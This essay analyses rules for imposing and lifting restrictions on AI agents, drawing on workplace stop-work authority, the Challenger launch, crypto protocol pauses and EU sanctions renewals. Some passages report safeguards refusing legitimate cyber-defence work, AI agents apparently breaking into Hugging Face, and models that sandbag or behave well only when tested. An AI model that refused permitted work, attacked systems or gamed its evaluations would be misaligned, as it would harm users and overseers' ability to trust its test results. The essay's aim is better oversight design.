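Researchers can compare accident rates before and after a site introduces a new safety power, but serious accidents are so rare that chance can hide a real effect. Suppose a site averages two serious accidents a year, and a new power to stop work halves that average. If accidents happen independently of one another, the year after the change will have fewer than the year before about 61% of the time. If the power does nothing, this will still happen about 40% of the time. One site's record is therefore very weak evidence.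 Companies may also adopt a safety policy after an unusually bad year, when accidents would probably have fallen anyway.

An AI agent's overseers have an advantage over those of a building site, because they can keep the frozen invoices and check later which were fake.

### Stopping a dangerous job

Many employers give their staff stop-work authority. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* defines this as letting an employee at any level halt a job when a hazard appears imminent. For example, a new labourer who sees a trench wall cracking could order everyone out without asking the site manager.

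The labourer doesn't necessarily decide when work resumes. According to Work Safe Kit, an online safety guide, the stop should last until competent people have dealt with the hazard or confirmed that the work is safe. Under such a policy, an engineer could inspect the trench and restart the job even if the labourer still had doubts. This makes tightening easy without giving every worker a lasting veto.

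It is harder to say how often workers use the power. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), one of the researchers spent three months at a water utility and went out with six crews who repaired burst mains and leaks. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them over to another crew. They found this easy when they could treat it as choosing the best way to get the job done, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision.

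Safety procedures sometimes made the crews consider stopping but rarely made them stop. If a crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably have the same problem, so handing over the job seemed pointless. Havinga and colleagues suggest that employers give crews other ways to complete a job, which the crews can arrange themselves. For the purchasing agent, this might mean having a clerk ready to place urgent orders, so that the auditor could stop the agent without leaving the company short of supplies.

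The study covered ten operators at one utility and counted any case in which a crew considered or decided not to finish a job as planned. Many of those cases may have had little to do with danger.

Some deterrents to stopping work are social. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that whether workers stop depends on circumstances as well as willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues' summary, focus group participants mentioned fear of others' reactions, disagreement about the risk, and job security. A formal policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. A practitioner quoted by SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, adds being new to the crew and hearing colleagues say that they have always done it this way.

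Investigators can discourage stops too. H2tools, a hydrogen-safety website, describes a plant operator who was uneasy about using stop-work authority because investigators had second-guessed earlier stops. In their reports, the investigators described how the operators could have fixed the problem while keeping the process running. They sometimes suggested disciplinary action, although the employer took none. An auditor who freezes an AI agent's payments on the busiest day of the year could expect a similar review.

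None of this shows that accident rates fall. An article from IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, describes a meeting where safety managers from several construction companies credited their own policies for better safety results. The writer, a guest at the meeting, doubts that stop-work authority works as well in practice as in theory. *Barriers of Occupational Safety Implementation in Infrastructure Projects* reports a survey of building projects in Gaza in which consultants and contractors ranked safety engineers' lack of powers, such as the power to stop work, first among 20 management barriers to safety. The ranking reflects the opinions of people in the industry and doesn't measure accidents.

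The evidence on a related kind of training is discouraging. Early courses for airline crews taught junior staff to challenge their superiors. Some courses made people more willing to speak up during exercises, but according to Havinga and colleagues, researchers haven't found that crew training as a whole improves safety. Serious accidents are so rare, however, that researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

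A stop-work policy can also shift blame from employers to workers. Some employers make workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which lets management hold them responsible after an accident. A safety professional quoted by Safety+Health warns that employers shouldn't rely on staff to refuse unsafe work, because employers shouldn't assign it at all. Similarly, a developer could release a poorly tested agent and later blame the auditor for failing to stop it.

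### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The forecast overnight low was about 18°F (−8°C). Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rings too stiff to keep hot gas from escaping.

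Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA by telephone not to launch unless the seals were at least 53°F (12°C). That was their temperature on the coldest previous launch, when gas had leaked past some of them. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it. At that point, Thiokol could have prevented the launch by sticking to its recommendation.

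NASA's managers pressed Thiokol to drop its objection to the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He and others also questioned the evidence, since gas had leaked past a seal on a warm day too. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

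Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard. The NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. NASA bought all its shuttle boosters from Thiokol and had been considering a second supplier. The engineers understood the danger best, but the company held the veto, and its managers had a contract to protect. An outside auditor that earned most of its income from one AI developer would be in much the same position.

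The argument had also reversed the usual burden of proof, and a veto is much weaker if its holder must prove the danger before using it. Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening it was trying to prove that the launch was unsafe. The engineers couldn't prove that with data from the few cold launches they had.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that NASA and Thiokol had accepted damage to the seals for years, until it seemed normal, and that managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to protect a contract. If she is right, protecting Thiokol's income might not have been enough to save the crew. Requiring McDonald's signature would have stopped the launch that morning, but it would also have let him stop any launch over a mistaken fear.

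### Pausing a crypto lending protocol

Some software lets one party stop an activity without anyone else's agreement. Compound, a well-known crypto lending protocol, is a set of programs that holds users' digital assets and lends them out under rules that owners of the protocol's token can vote to change. A "pause guardian" can halt deposits, new loans, transfers and forced sales of borrowers' collateral, but only a vote can restart them. This is close to a ratchet rule, although restarting takes a majority rather than everyone's consent. The guardian can't stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money, so they can still leave while they wait for a vote.

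A pause helped reverse a theft from a user of another protocol, Venus, in September 2025. An attacker had tricked the user into handing over control of an account, putting about $13.5 million at risk. By Venus's own account, it paused the protocol within about 20 minutes, before the attacker could remove the assets. In an emergency vote, token holders then approved a forced sale of the attacker's position, and the user recovered the money within a day. The pause also disrupted users who had nothing to do with the theft.

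Compound's guardian couldn't help when the protocol overpaid users in 2021, because the guardian's powers didn't cover rewards paid in Compound's own token, COMP. Token holders had approved a change to those rewards, Proposal 62, by 729,781 votes to none, but it contained a coding error that let some users claim far more COMP than they were owed. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported in the first hours that users had already claimed about 168,000 tokens, worth around $50 million. Robert Leshner, who founded the company that built Compound, said that nobody had a control to switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days. He estimated that users could take at most 280,000 tokens, worth about $80 million.

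| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Proposal 62 takes effect. Within hours, a developer submits Proposal 63, which would switch off COMP rewards for the time being. |
| 3 October | Someone uses a function open to the public to move about 202,000 more tokens into the faulty contract. |
| 6 October | The developer cancels Proposal 63 after the vote. |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 takes effect and corrects the error. |
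| 14 October | Token holders are voting on Proposal 65, which would restore normal claims in every market. |

Estimates of the loss grew during those nine days. *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) reported $90 million on 1 October, and Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* put the loss above $100 million. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported that users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed tokens, 130,000 had never left the contract, and about 200,000 were still missing. At the price implied by Leshner's estimate, the missing tokens were worth about $57 million.

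A guardian with power over rewards could have prevented much of this. Users wrongly claimed about 363,000 tokens. Stopping the payments once they had taken 168,000 would have saved the other 195,000 or so, worth about $56 million. Compound instead put this tightening through the same seven-day process as any other change. That process is meant to give people time to find mistakes, but the mistake in Proposal 62 had already passed through it.

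A pause would also have had drawbacks. Proposal 63 won about 87% of the votes cast, but its author cancelled it because it would have made some transactions fail for other companies whose software relied on claiming COMP. Proposal 64 corrected the error without causing those failures and let users in unaffected markets keep earning rewards. A guardian acting in the first hour might have caused the failures that Proposal 63's author avoided, though saving $56 million would probably have justified many of them.

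### Restrictions that reduce safety

Restrictions can block actions that prevent harm, which undermines the assumption behind a ratchet rule that adding one is the safe choice. For example, if the evaluator forbids any change to the purchasing agent's code until it finishes a review, the developer can't install its fix for double payments. Similarly, if the auditor uses a second AI system to look for suspicious invoices, a rule against letting AI read payment records would protect suppliers' privacy but disable the auditor's monitoring.

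The safeguards on AI models can have this effect on people who defend computer systems, who usually can't lift them.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained the attacker's real commands and code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. OpenAI later reported that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

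This is one company's account, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company didn't name the American model that had failed to help. Hugging Face also hosts and promotes models of the kind it switched to. Even so, it said the episode wasn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in 2,390 requests from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, including 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

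Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed the claims of permission, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is frustrating for honest defenders, but there is some reason for suspicion, since attackers can claim permission too.

These rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases. In a check of 200 responses, the search flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers flagged 35%. If it overcounted by the same proportion throughout, the true overall rate would be about 8.5%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malicious software might well contain. The three models also date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how current safeguards behave.

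In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested newer models on both defence and offence. For defence, the models used a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about recorded attacks on it. For offence, they tried to break into test systems in 39 challenges. The researchers ran every task three times.

| Model | Defensive attempts with a refusal (of 93) | Offensive attempts refused (of 117) |
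|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |

On these tasks, the strictest models distinguished investigation from attack quite well. But companies also hire people to attack their own systems and find weaknesses, and Fable would have been useless to those testers. A criminal could still have used DeepSeek v4 Flash, which refused none of the offensive challenges and solved 86% of them. Denying everyone a model protects people less when attackers can easily find another.

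Talos, the security research group at the technology company Cisco, had a much worse experience with Fable. It gave models 80,054 simulated log records and asked them to judge whether the data was real, a task that uses many of the same methods as investigating an attack. In early tests, safeguards blocked 21 of Fable's 31 attempts. Talos had to leave Fable out of its main comparison, even though its account was in an Anthropic programme that relaxes the safeguards for recognised security professionals. GPT-5.6 Sol completed every planned review at all six settings that Talos reported.

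Safeguards interrupted about 5% of Fable's defensive attempts in one test and 68% in the other. The tests used different tasks and different software to run the model, and Talos retried some of the blocked attempts, so we can't tell what caused the gap.

Whether such safeguards still make people safer depends on how many attacks they prevent. Suppose that an attack succeeds 20% of the time when the defenders can use the model and 40% of the time when it refuses to help them. Let *d* be the share of defensive requests that the safeguards block, and *x* the share of attacks that they prevent altogether. An attacker who simply switches to another model doesn't count towards *x*. The safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks only if:

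(1 − *x*)(0.2 + 0.2*d*) < 0.2, which simplifies to *x* > *d*/(1 + *d*)

If the safeguards block 5% of defensive requests, they need to prevent only about 5% of attacks to be worthwhile, but if they block 68%, they need to prevent about 40%. The success rates behind these estimates are invented, and defenders can switch models too, as Hugging Face did. A refusal then mostly delays them, which matters most while an attacker is still inside the system.

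## Which changes to the rule would reduce needless restriction?

The most promising change is to let any party restrict an AI system at once, but have the restriction soon lapse unless another party has reviewed the evidence and backs it. Writing down in advance what evidence would end the restriction also helps. An expiry date can backfire if every party must agree to renew the restriction, because any party can then veto the renewal. EU governments used that veto over sanctions on Russia in September 2026.

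### Changing how many parties must agree

The table reruns the five-party model with the same voting probabilities. In the last column, only the auditor can see the danger.

| Rule | Safe but restricted | Dangerous but unrestricted | Dangerous but unrestricted, one party sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet rule | 27.7% | 0.03% | 14.8% |
| Majority both ways | 0.12% | 6.5% | 99.0% |
| One to tighten, majority to loosen | 18.6% | 5.5% | 55.9% |
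| Two to tighten, all to loosen | 3.7% | 0.03% | 49.5% |
| Intersection rule | 23.7% | 0.05% | 17.9% |
| 30-day hold, then yearly review | 20.0% | 0.5% | 46.3% |

The compromise of letting one party tighten and a majority loosen does badly here. A majority still wrongly lifts a needed constraint about every 17 months. Letting one party restore it saves little time, because a majority would restore it in just over a month anyway. Any one party can also still add a needless constraint. With a 10% chance of danger, either the ratchet rule or majority voting does less harm than this compromise, whatever the ratio of harms.

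Requiring two parties to agree before tightening a constraint, and all five before loosening it, looks much better. In any month, the chance that at least one party wrongly wants to restrict a safe system is 22.6%, but the chance that two or more do is only 2.3%. If the system is dangerous, two or more will notice 96.9% of the time, and the constraint then ends only if all five are wrong at once. This rule beats majority voting once under-restriction does about five times as much harm as over-restriction, whereas the threshold for the ratchet rule is 39 times.

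But the rule needs two parties to notice the danger. If only the auditor reads the payment records, the auditor has to wait until another party votes for the constraint by mistake. In that case, the constraint takes about seven and a half months to start, and the dangerous agent runs without it half the time.

In the model of the intersection rule, each party decides every month whether to keep or lift its own restriction. On a safe system, each party has a restriction in force 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9) = 5.3% of the time, so at least one of the five parties has one in force 23.7% of the time. That is only slightly better than the ratchet rule, because the model assumes all five parties review every restriction promptly. The intersection rule helps more when the other parties are slow to answer or want payment for their consent.

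Letting the party that imposed a restriction lift it alone can fail if that party has no reason to review it, as with American agencies and their old classified documents. The party may also disappear. If a company replaces its auditor, the new auditor should have to adopt the old one's restrictions within a month or let them lapse. A single party is also easier to pressure than a group. Thiokol's managers, for example, withdrew their advice against launching Challenger after NASA objected to it.

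### A 30-day hold within a yearly review

Suppose any party can impose a limit for 30 days. The limit then lapses unless three of the five parties vote to keep it. If they do, it lasts another 12 months, then lapses unless three vote to renew it. As before, each party votes to keep a needless limit 10% of the time and a needed one 80% of the time.

If the agent is safe, a majority votes to keep the limit only 0.86% of the time. The average needless limit therefore lasts:

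1 + 0.0086 × 12/(1 − 0.0086) ≈ 1.1 months

A limit on the safe agent lasts 1.1 months on average, and the average gap before the next limit is 4.4 months, so the safe agent is restricted 1.1/(1.1 + 4.4) = 20% of the time. For a dangerous agent, a majority votes to keep the limit 94.2% of the time, and the limit lasts about 196 months on average. The dangerous agent is unrestricted about 0.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% when a majority can lift the limit in any month. Voting less often gives the parties fewer chances to lift a needed limit by mistake.

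A yearly review also makes mistakes last longer. If each party had a 40% chance of voting to keep a needless limit, the safe agent would be restricted 60% of the time under yearly review, compared with 25% under monthly majority votes and 74% under the ratchet rule.

Most of the 20% comes from the holds themselves. Shortening them to seven days would cut the figure to about 7% and leave the protection almost unchanged, provided the parties could check the evidence in a week.

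When only one party sees a danger, a hold protects against it if that party uses the time to persuade the others. If the auditor imposes a limit without explaining why, the others usually let it lapse, and the dangerous agent is unrestricted 46% of the time. If the auditor shows them the double payments and they vote accordingly from then on, the agent is unrestricted 0.7% of the time.

The main loophole is that holds can be repeated, as with the Director-General's 30-day power in the draft treaties. A second hold should therefore require new evidence, with one extension allowed when a test is already running.

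### When expiry gives each party a veto

Expiry shifts power to whoever can block a renewal. The EU's sanctions on people and organisations linked to Russia's war in Ukraine used to lapse every six months unless all 27 member states renewed them. A renewal in March 2026 covered about 2,600 people and organisations, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

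The short term was itself the result of a veto. Newsbomb's *Σλοβακία* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico, describes it as a compromise with Hungary, whose government under Viktor Orbán then used each expiry date to win concessions. Orbán had left office by the time the next renewal was due on 15 September 2026, but Slovakia used the same tactic. According to *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026), it refused a 12-month renewal and demanded that several people be removed from the list.

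France unexpectedly backed removing the billionaire Alisher Usmanov from the EU's Russia sanctions list. Luxembourg wanted to remove another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman, who was suing it for €15 billion over his frozen assets. Without a deal, more than 2,500 people and organisations could have come off the list at once, according to Il Foglio's *Brussels remains divided over sanctions against Russia* (2026). Governments gave themselves another week to agree.

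On 22 September, EU members agreed to remove two oligarchs, including Usmanov, from the Russia sanctions list and renew most of the other listings for 36 months. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) reported that Latvia had strongly opposed the removals and Belgium had abstained. Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations, called the result a "difficult compromise", according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026). Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) reported that France had sought his removal as part of a prisoner release with Azerbaijan. The deadline therefore produced a bargain more than a review of the evidence against him.

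The longer term matters because each renewal gives every government another chance to refuse. If each of 27 governments independently agreed to a renewal 99% of the time, all of them would agree 76% of the time, and the sanctions would survive six renewals in three years only about 20% of the time. In practice they survived far more than six renewals, presumably because governments that threatened to refuse usually wanted something in return for agreeing.

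The EU had already removed the veto over renewing a larger restriction. In 2022 it froze the Russian central bank's assets, and that freeze also needed unanimous renewal every six months. Hungary repeatedly threatened to refuse, according to MIA's *EU agrees to freeze Russian state assets indefinitely* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that governments were discussing a loan to Ukraine based on these assets, and that one veto could have forced the EU to return the assets to Russia. On 12 December 2025, the Council of the EU moved the freeze to an emergency clause that allows decisions by qualified majority, according to the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2025).

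The freeze no longer has an expiry date. Under Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), it ends when three conditions are all met:

- Russia ends its war against Ukraine.
- Russia pays enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions have "objectively ceased" to pose a serious risk of severe economic difficulties in the EU.

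A single state used to be able to end the freeze, but no state can now end it or keep it in place alone. The regulation sets written criteria for ending the freeze, though someone still has to decide whether Russia has met them. The European Commission must review the freeze by the end of 2026 and every year after that. Once the criteria are met, the Council is supposed to amend the regulation on a proposal from the Commission. The freeze could continue even then if the Commission made no proposal, or if governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population voted against it.

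Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) objects that the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets is in effect permanent, and that the Council used an economic power for what is mainly foreign policy. The bank has asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). SIEPS warns that governments that strongly opposed the change may block other decisions that still need unanimity. An AI developer that lost its veto over one limit might likewise block other decisions that still need its consent.

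Renewing an AI constraint should not require every party's agreement. If any three of five parties can renew it, no single party can extend the constraint or force it to lapse.

### Do deadlines lead to real reviews?

Legislatures often routinely renew laws that have sunset clauses, which set an expiry date. After the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, the British Parliament passed a temporary anti-terrorism act that was due to lapse after six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. In the United States, 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

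The deadline on one of the remaining powers did make a difference. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using this power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the power came up for renewal. That power and two others lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on an extension in time.

We can't tell from these few well-known cases how often a deadline leads to a serious review. They also concern powers that governments wanted to keep, whereas an AI developer usually wants a restriction to end. But they suggest that a deadline helps most when somebody has new evidence and needs an occasion to use it.

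Requiring parties to give reasons can make it harder to renew limits routinely. Any party that wants to keep a limit would have to explain in writing, within 30 days, what evidence now supports it. Silence would count as consent to lift the limit. Suppose each of the five parties fails to answer 20% of the time, and otherwise votes on a needless limit as before. If silence counts as refusal, all five approve removal only 19% of the time, and removal takes about five months. Counting silence as consent raises the approval rate to 66% and shortens removal to a month and a half.

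Counting silence as consent also weakens protection. It raises the chance of lifting a needed limit at any one review from 0.03% to 0.6%. At the higher rate, monthly reviews would lift a needed limit about once in 14 years. A party could also meet the duty with a stock sentence such as "the risk remains under review". An independent reviewer can guard against that, and the reform of the UN's Al-Qaida list is the best evidence that such a reviewer can help.

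A deadline also needs a fallback in case the reviewer doesn't act. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* cites a proposed US law that would let AI whistleblowers go straight to federal court if the Department of Labor hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days. A hostile department could still block this route by issuing a badly reasoned decision on day 179, but it would have to take a position on the record. For the purchasing agent, the parties could name an outside tester in advance to take over if the evaluator doesn't answer within two weeks.

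### Writing the release test in advance

A party that adds a limit can also write down what evidence would end it. This makes it harder to demand more proof after the developer has met the original demand, and it gives the developer a definite goal.

The test must be long enough that an unfixed agent would rarely pass by luck. Suppose the double-payment fault affects 2% of invoices. An unfixed agent would process 50 invoices without an error 36% of the time, but 150 invoices only about 5% of the time. Earlier, we found that the threshold should go back to $1,000 only if the chance that the fault remains is below 2.5%. If the parties think before the test that the fix is equally likely to have worked or failed, the agent must process at least 182 invoices without an error to meet that limit.

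Dangerous abilities are much harder to test for than double payments. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published a guide to "if-then commitments", under which a developer must add specified safeguards if its model gains a specified ability. One such ability is guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The most informative test would ask novices to make and release one with the model's help, but that would be too dangerous to run.

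Developers therefore mostly use easier tests. If a model can't answer an expert's questions about biology, it probably can't replace the expert. Failing such a test is a reasonable ground for lifting a limit, but the test becomes less useful as models improve, because once a model passes, only a slower and more expensive test can show whether it is dangerous. The guide also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards start when a model comes close to the dangerous ability. A test for lifting limits would need a similar buffer, so that they are lifted only when a model is well short of that ability.

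Some recent proposals go further and let an AI agent's powers shrink and grow with the evidence. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls an agent's authority a "reversible governance state". The software checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to present conditions. Only evidence that passes both checks can support the agent's powers, which can never exceed a ceiling that a person has set.

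For example, a company might let a trading agent act alone after testing it in calm markets. If prices become volatile, the test results are still accurate but no longer apply. The software could then lower the agent's trading limit or require human approval, even though nobody has changed the agent or the policy. The agent could regain its powers if new evidence supported doing so.

Every change in the agent's powers also gets a new number. If the agent receives permission for an order under number 41, and the agent's limit falls before the order goes out, the number becomes 42. The software rejects the old permission, so the new limit applies even to orders waiting in a queue.

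Shajari tested this in one prototype with a simulated broker, both shrinking and restoring the agent's powers. The tests show only that the software followed its rules in those scenarios. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make the related argument that oversight should adapt to each task and be stricter for irreversible actions, but they did not test a system of this kind.

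These proposals depend on evidence that the agent itself may distort. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which AI models detected that they were being tested or deliberately did badly on ability tests. A model could therefore earn looser limits by hiding a dangerous ability or by behaving well only during tests.

A longer test doesn't solve this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a faulty purchasing agent recognises the test and avoids paying twice during it. Even after a million invoices without an error, the chance that the agent is faulty would be 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, far above the 2.5% cut-off. The evaluator would need a different kind of evidence, such as real invoices mixed in with ordinary work, or a check of the code that compares invoice numbers. If the parties can't get such evidence, a release test gives false confidence, and they should loosen the limit in small, reversible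 steps.

### Rationing vetoes and protecting a few limits

Giving each party a fixed number of vetoes would stop one party from refusing everything. Suppose the developer makes 12 requests a year to lift limits, and each of the other parties has three vetoes a year. A careful party that objects to 10% of requests will need more than three vetoes in only about 3% of years, while a party that wants to block all 12 requests will be able to block only three.

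The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a related system called storable votes. Committee members can save votes from decisions they care little about and spend them on those they care about most. If three parties get one vote for each of three decisions, the auditor could abstain on gift cards and office furniture, then cast all three votes against raising the payment threshold, outvoting the developer and evaluator if they cast one vote each. In laboratory experiments with Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey, Casella found that groups gained almost as much as theory predicted, although participants didn't follow the ideal strategies.

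Storable votes don't give anyone a veto, so those experiments are only indirect evidence for rationing vetoes. They also provide little evidence about safety decisions, where the parties are trying to find out a fact as well as satisfy their preferences. A ration is risky if the agent is dangerous. A party that vetoed 80% of monthly requests would use up its three vetoes in under four months on average. The developer could speed this up by submitting several trivial requests before the one it cared about.

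A few limits may still deserve the full ratchet rule. One sensible candidate is a ban on the agent editing its own payment records, because the parties need those records to decide whether any other limit is still necessary. Another is a ban on the agent changing its own permissions. Lifting either ban even once could be hard to reverse, and in the five-party model, a majority would almost certainly lift a needed constraint by mistake at least once in five years.

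The protected list could keep growing, since each party will want its favourite limit on it. Adding a limit to the list should therefore require everyone's consent too. Any party could still impose the limit as an ordinary hold while the others consider adding it to the list.

### The purchasing agent under the revised rule

For the original three parties, the best-supported combination is a short hold, confirmation by a second party and a written release test, with a yearly review as a backstop. The support comes mostly from the model and from institutions outside AI, since no one appears to have tested the whole combination on AI overseers. Rationing vetoes would add little, because with this combination no single party can keep an ordinary limit in force.

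1. On 3 March the auditor finds that the agent has paid some invoices twice. It cuts the approval threshold from $1,000 to $200 for seven days, which is long enough to check a few invoices. It records its reason and a release test: the agent must process 200 invoices, including some duplicates, without paying any of them twice.
2. By 10 March the evaluator has looked at the double payments and backs the limit, which now stays. If neither the evaluator nor the developer had backed it, the threshold would have returned to $1,000, and the auditor would have needed new evidence to cut it again.
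3. In June the developer fixes the fault. The evaluator runs the test on invoices that the developer hasn't seen, mixed in with the agent's normal work. If the evaluator doesn't act within two weeks, the outside tester takes over. If the agent passes, the threshold returns to $1,000 unless two parties object in writing.
4. If the limit is still in force the following March, it lapses unless two parties renew it.

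In the three-party version of the model, suppose the developer can request the test once a month, a safe agent always passes, and an agent that still has the fault passes by luck 1.8% of the time. If we leave out the yearly review, we estimate that the revised rule would restrict a safe agent about 4% of the time, down from 16% under the ratchet rule, and leave a dangerous agent unrestricted about 2% of the time, up from 0.8%. If the agent has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the revised rule does less harm than the ratchet rule unless leaving a dangerous agent unrestricted is more than about 100 times as harmful as restricting a safe one.

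Repeated testing causes most of the extra under-restriction. A faulty agent that takes the test every month has about a 19% chance of passing at least once in a year. The parties could reduce this risk by allowing a new test only after the developer has changed something and explained why the change should work.
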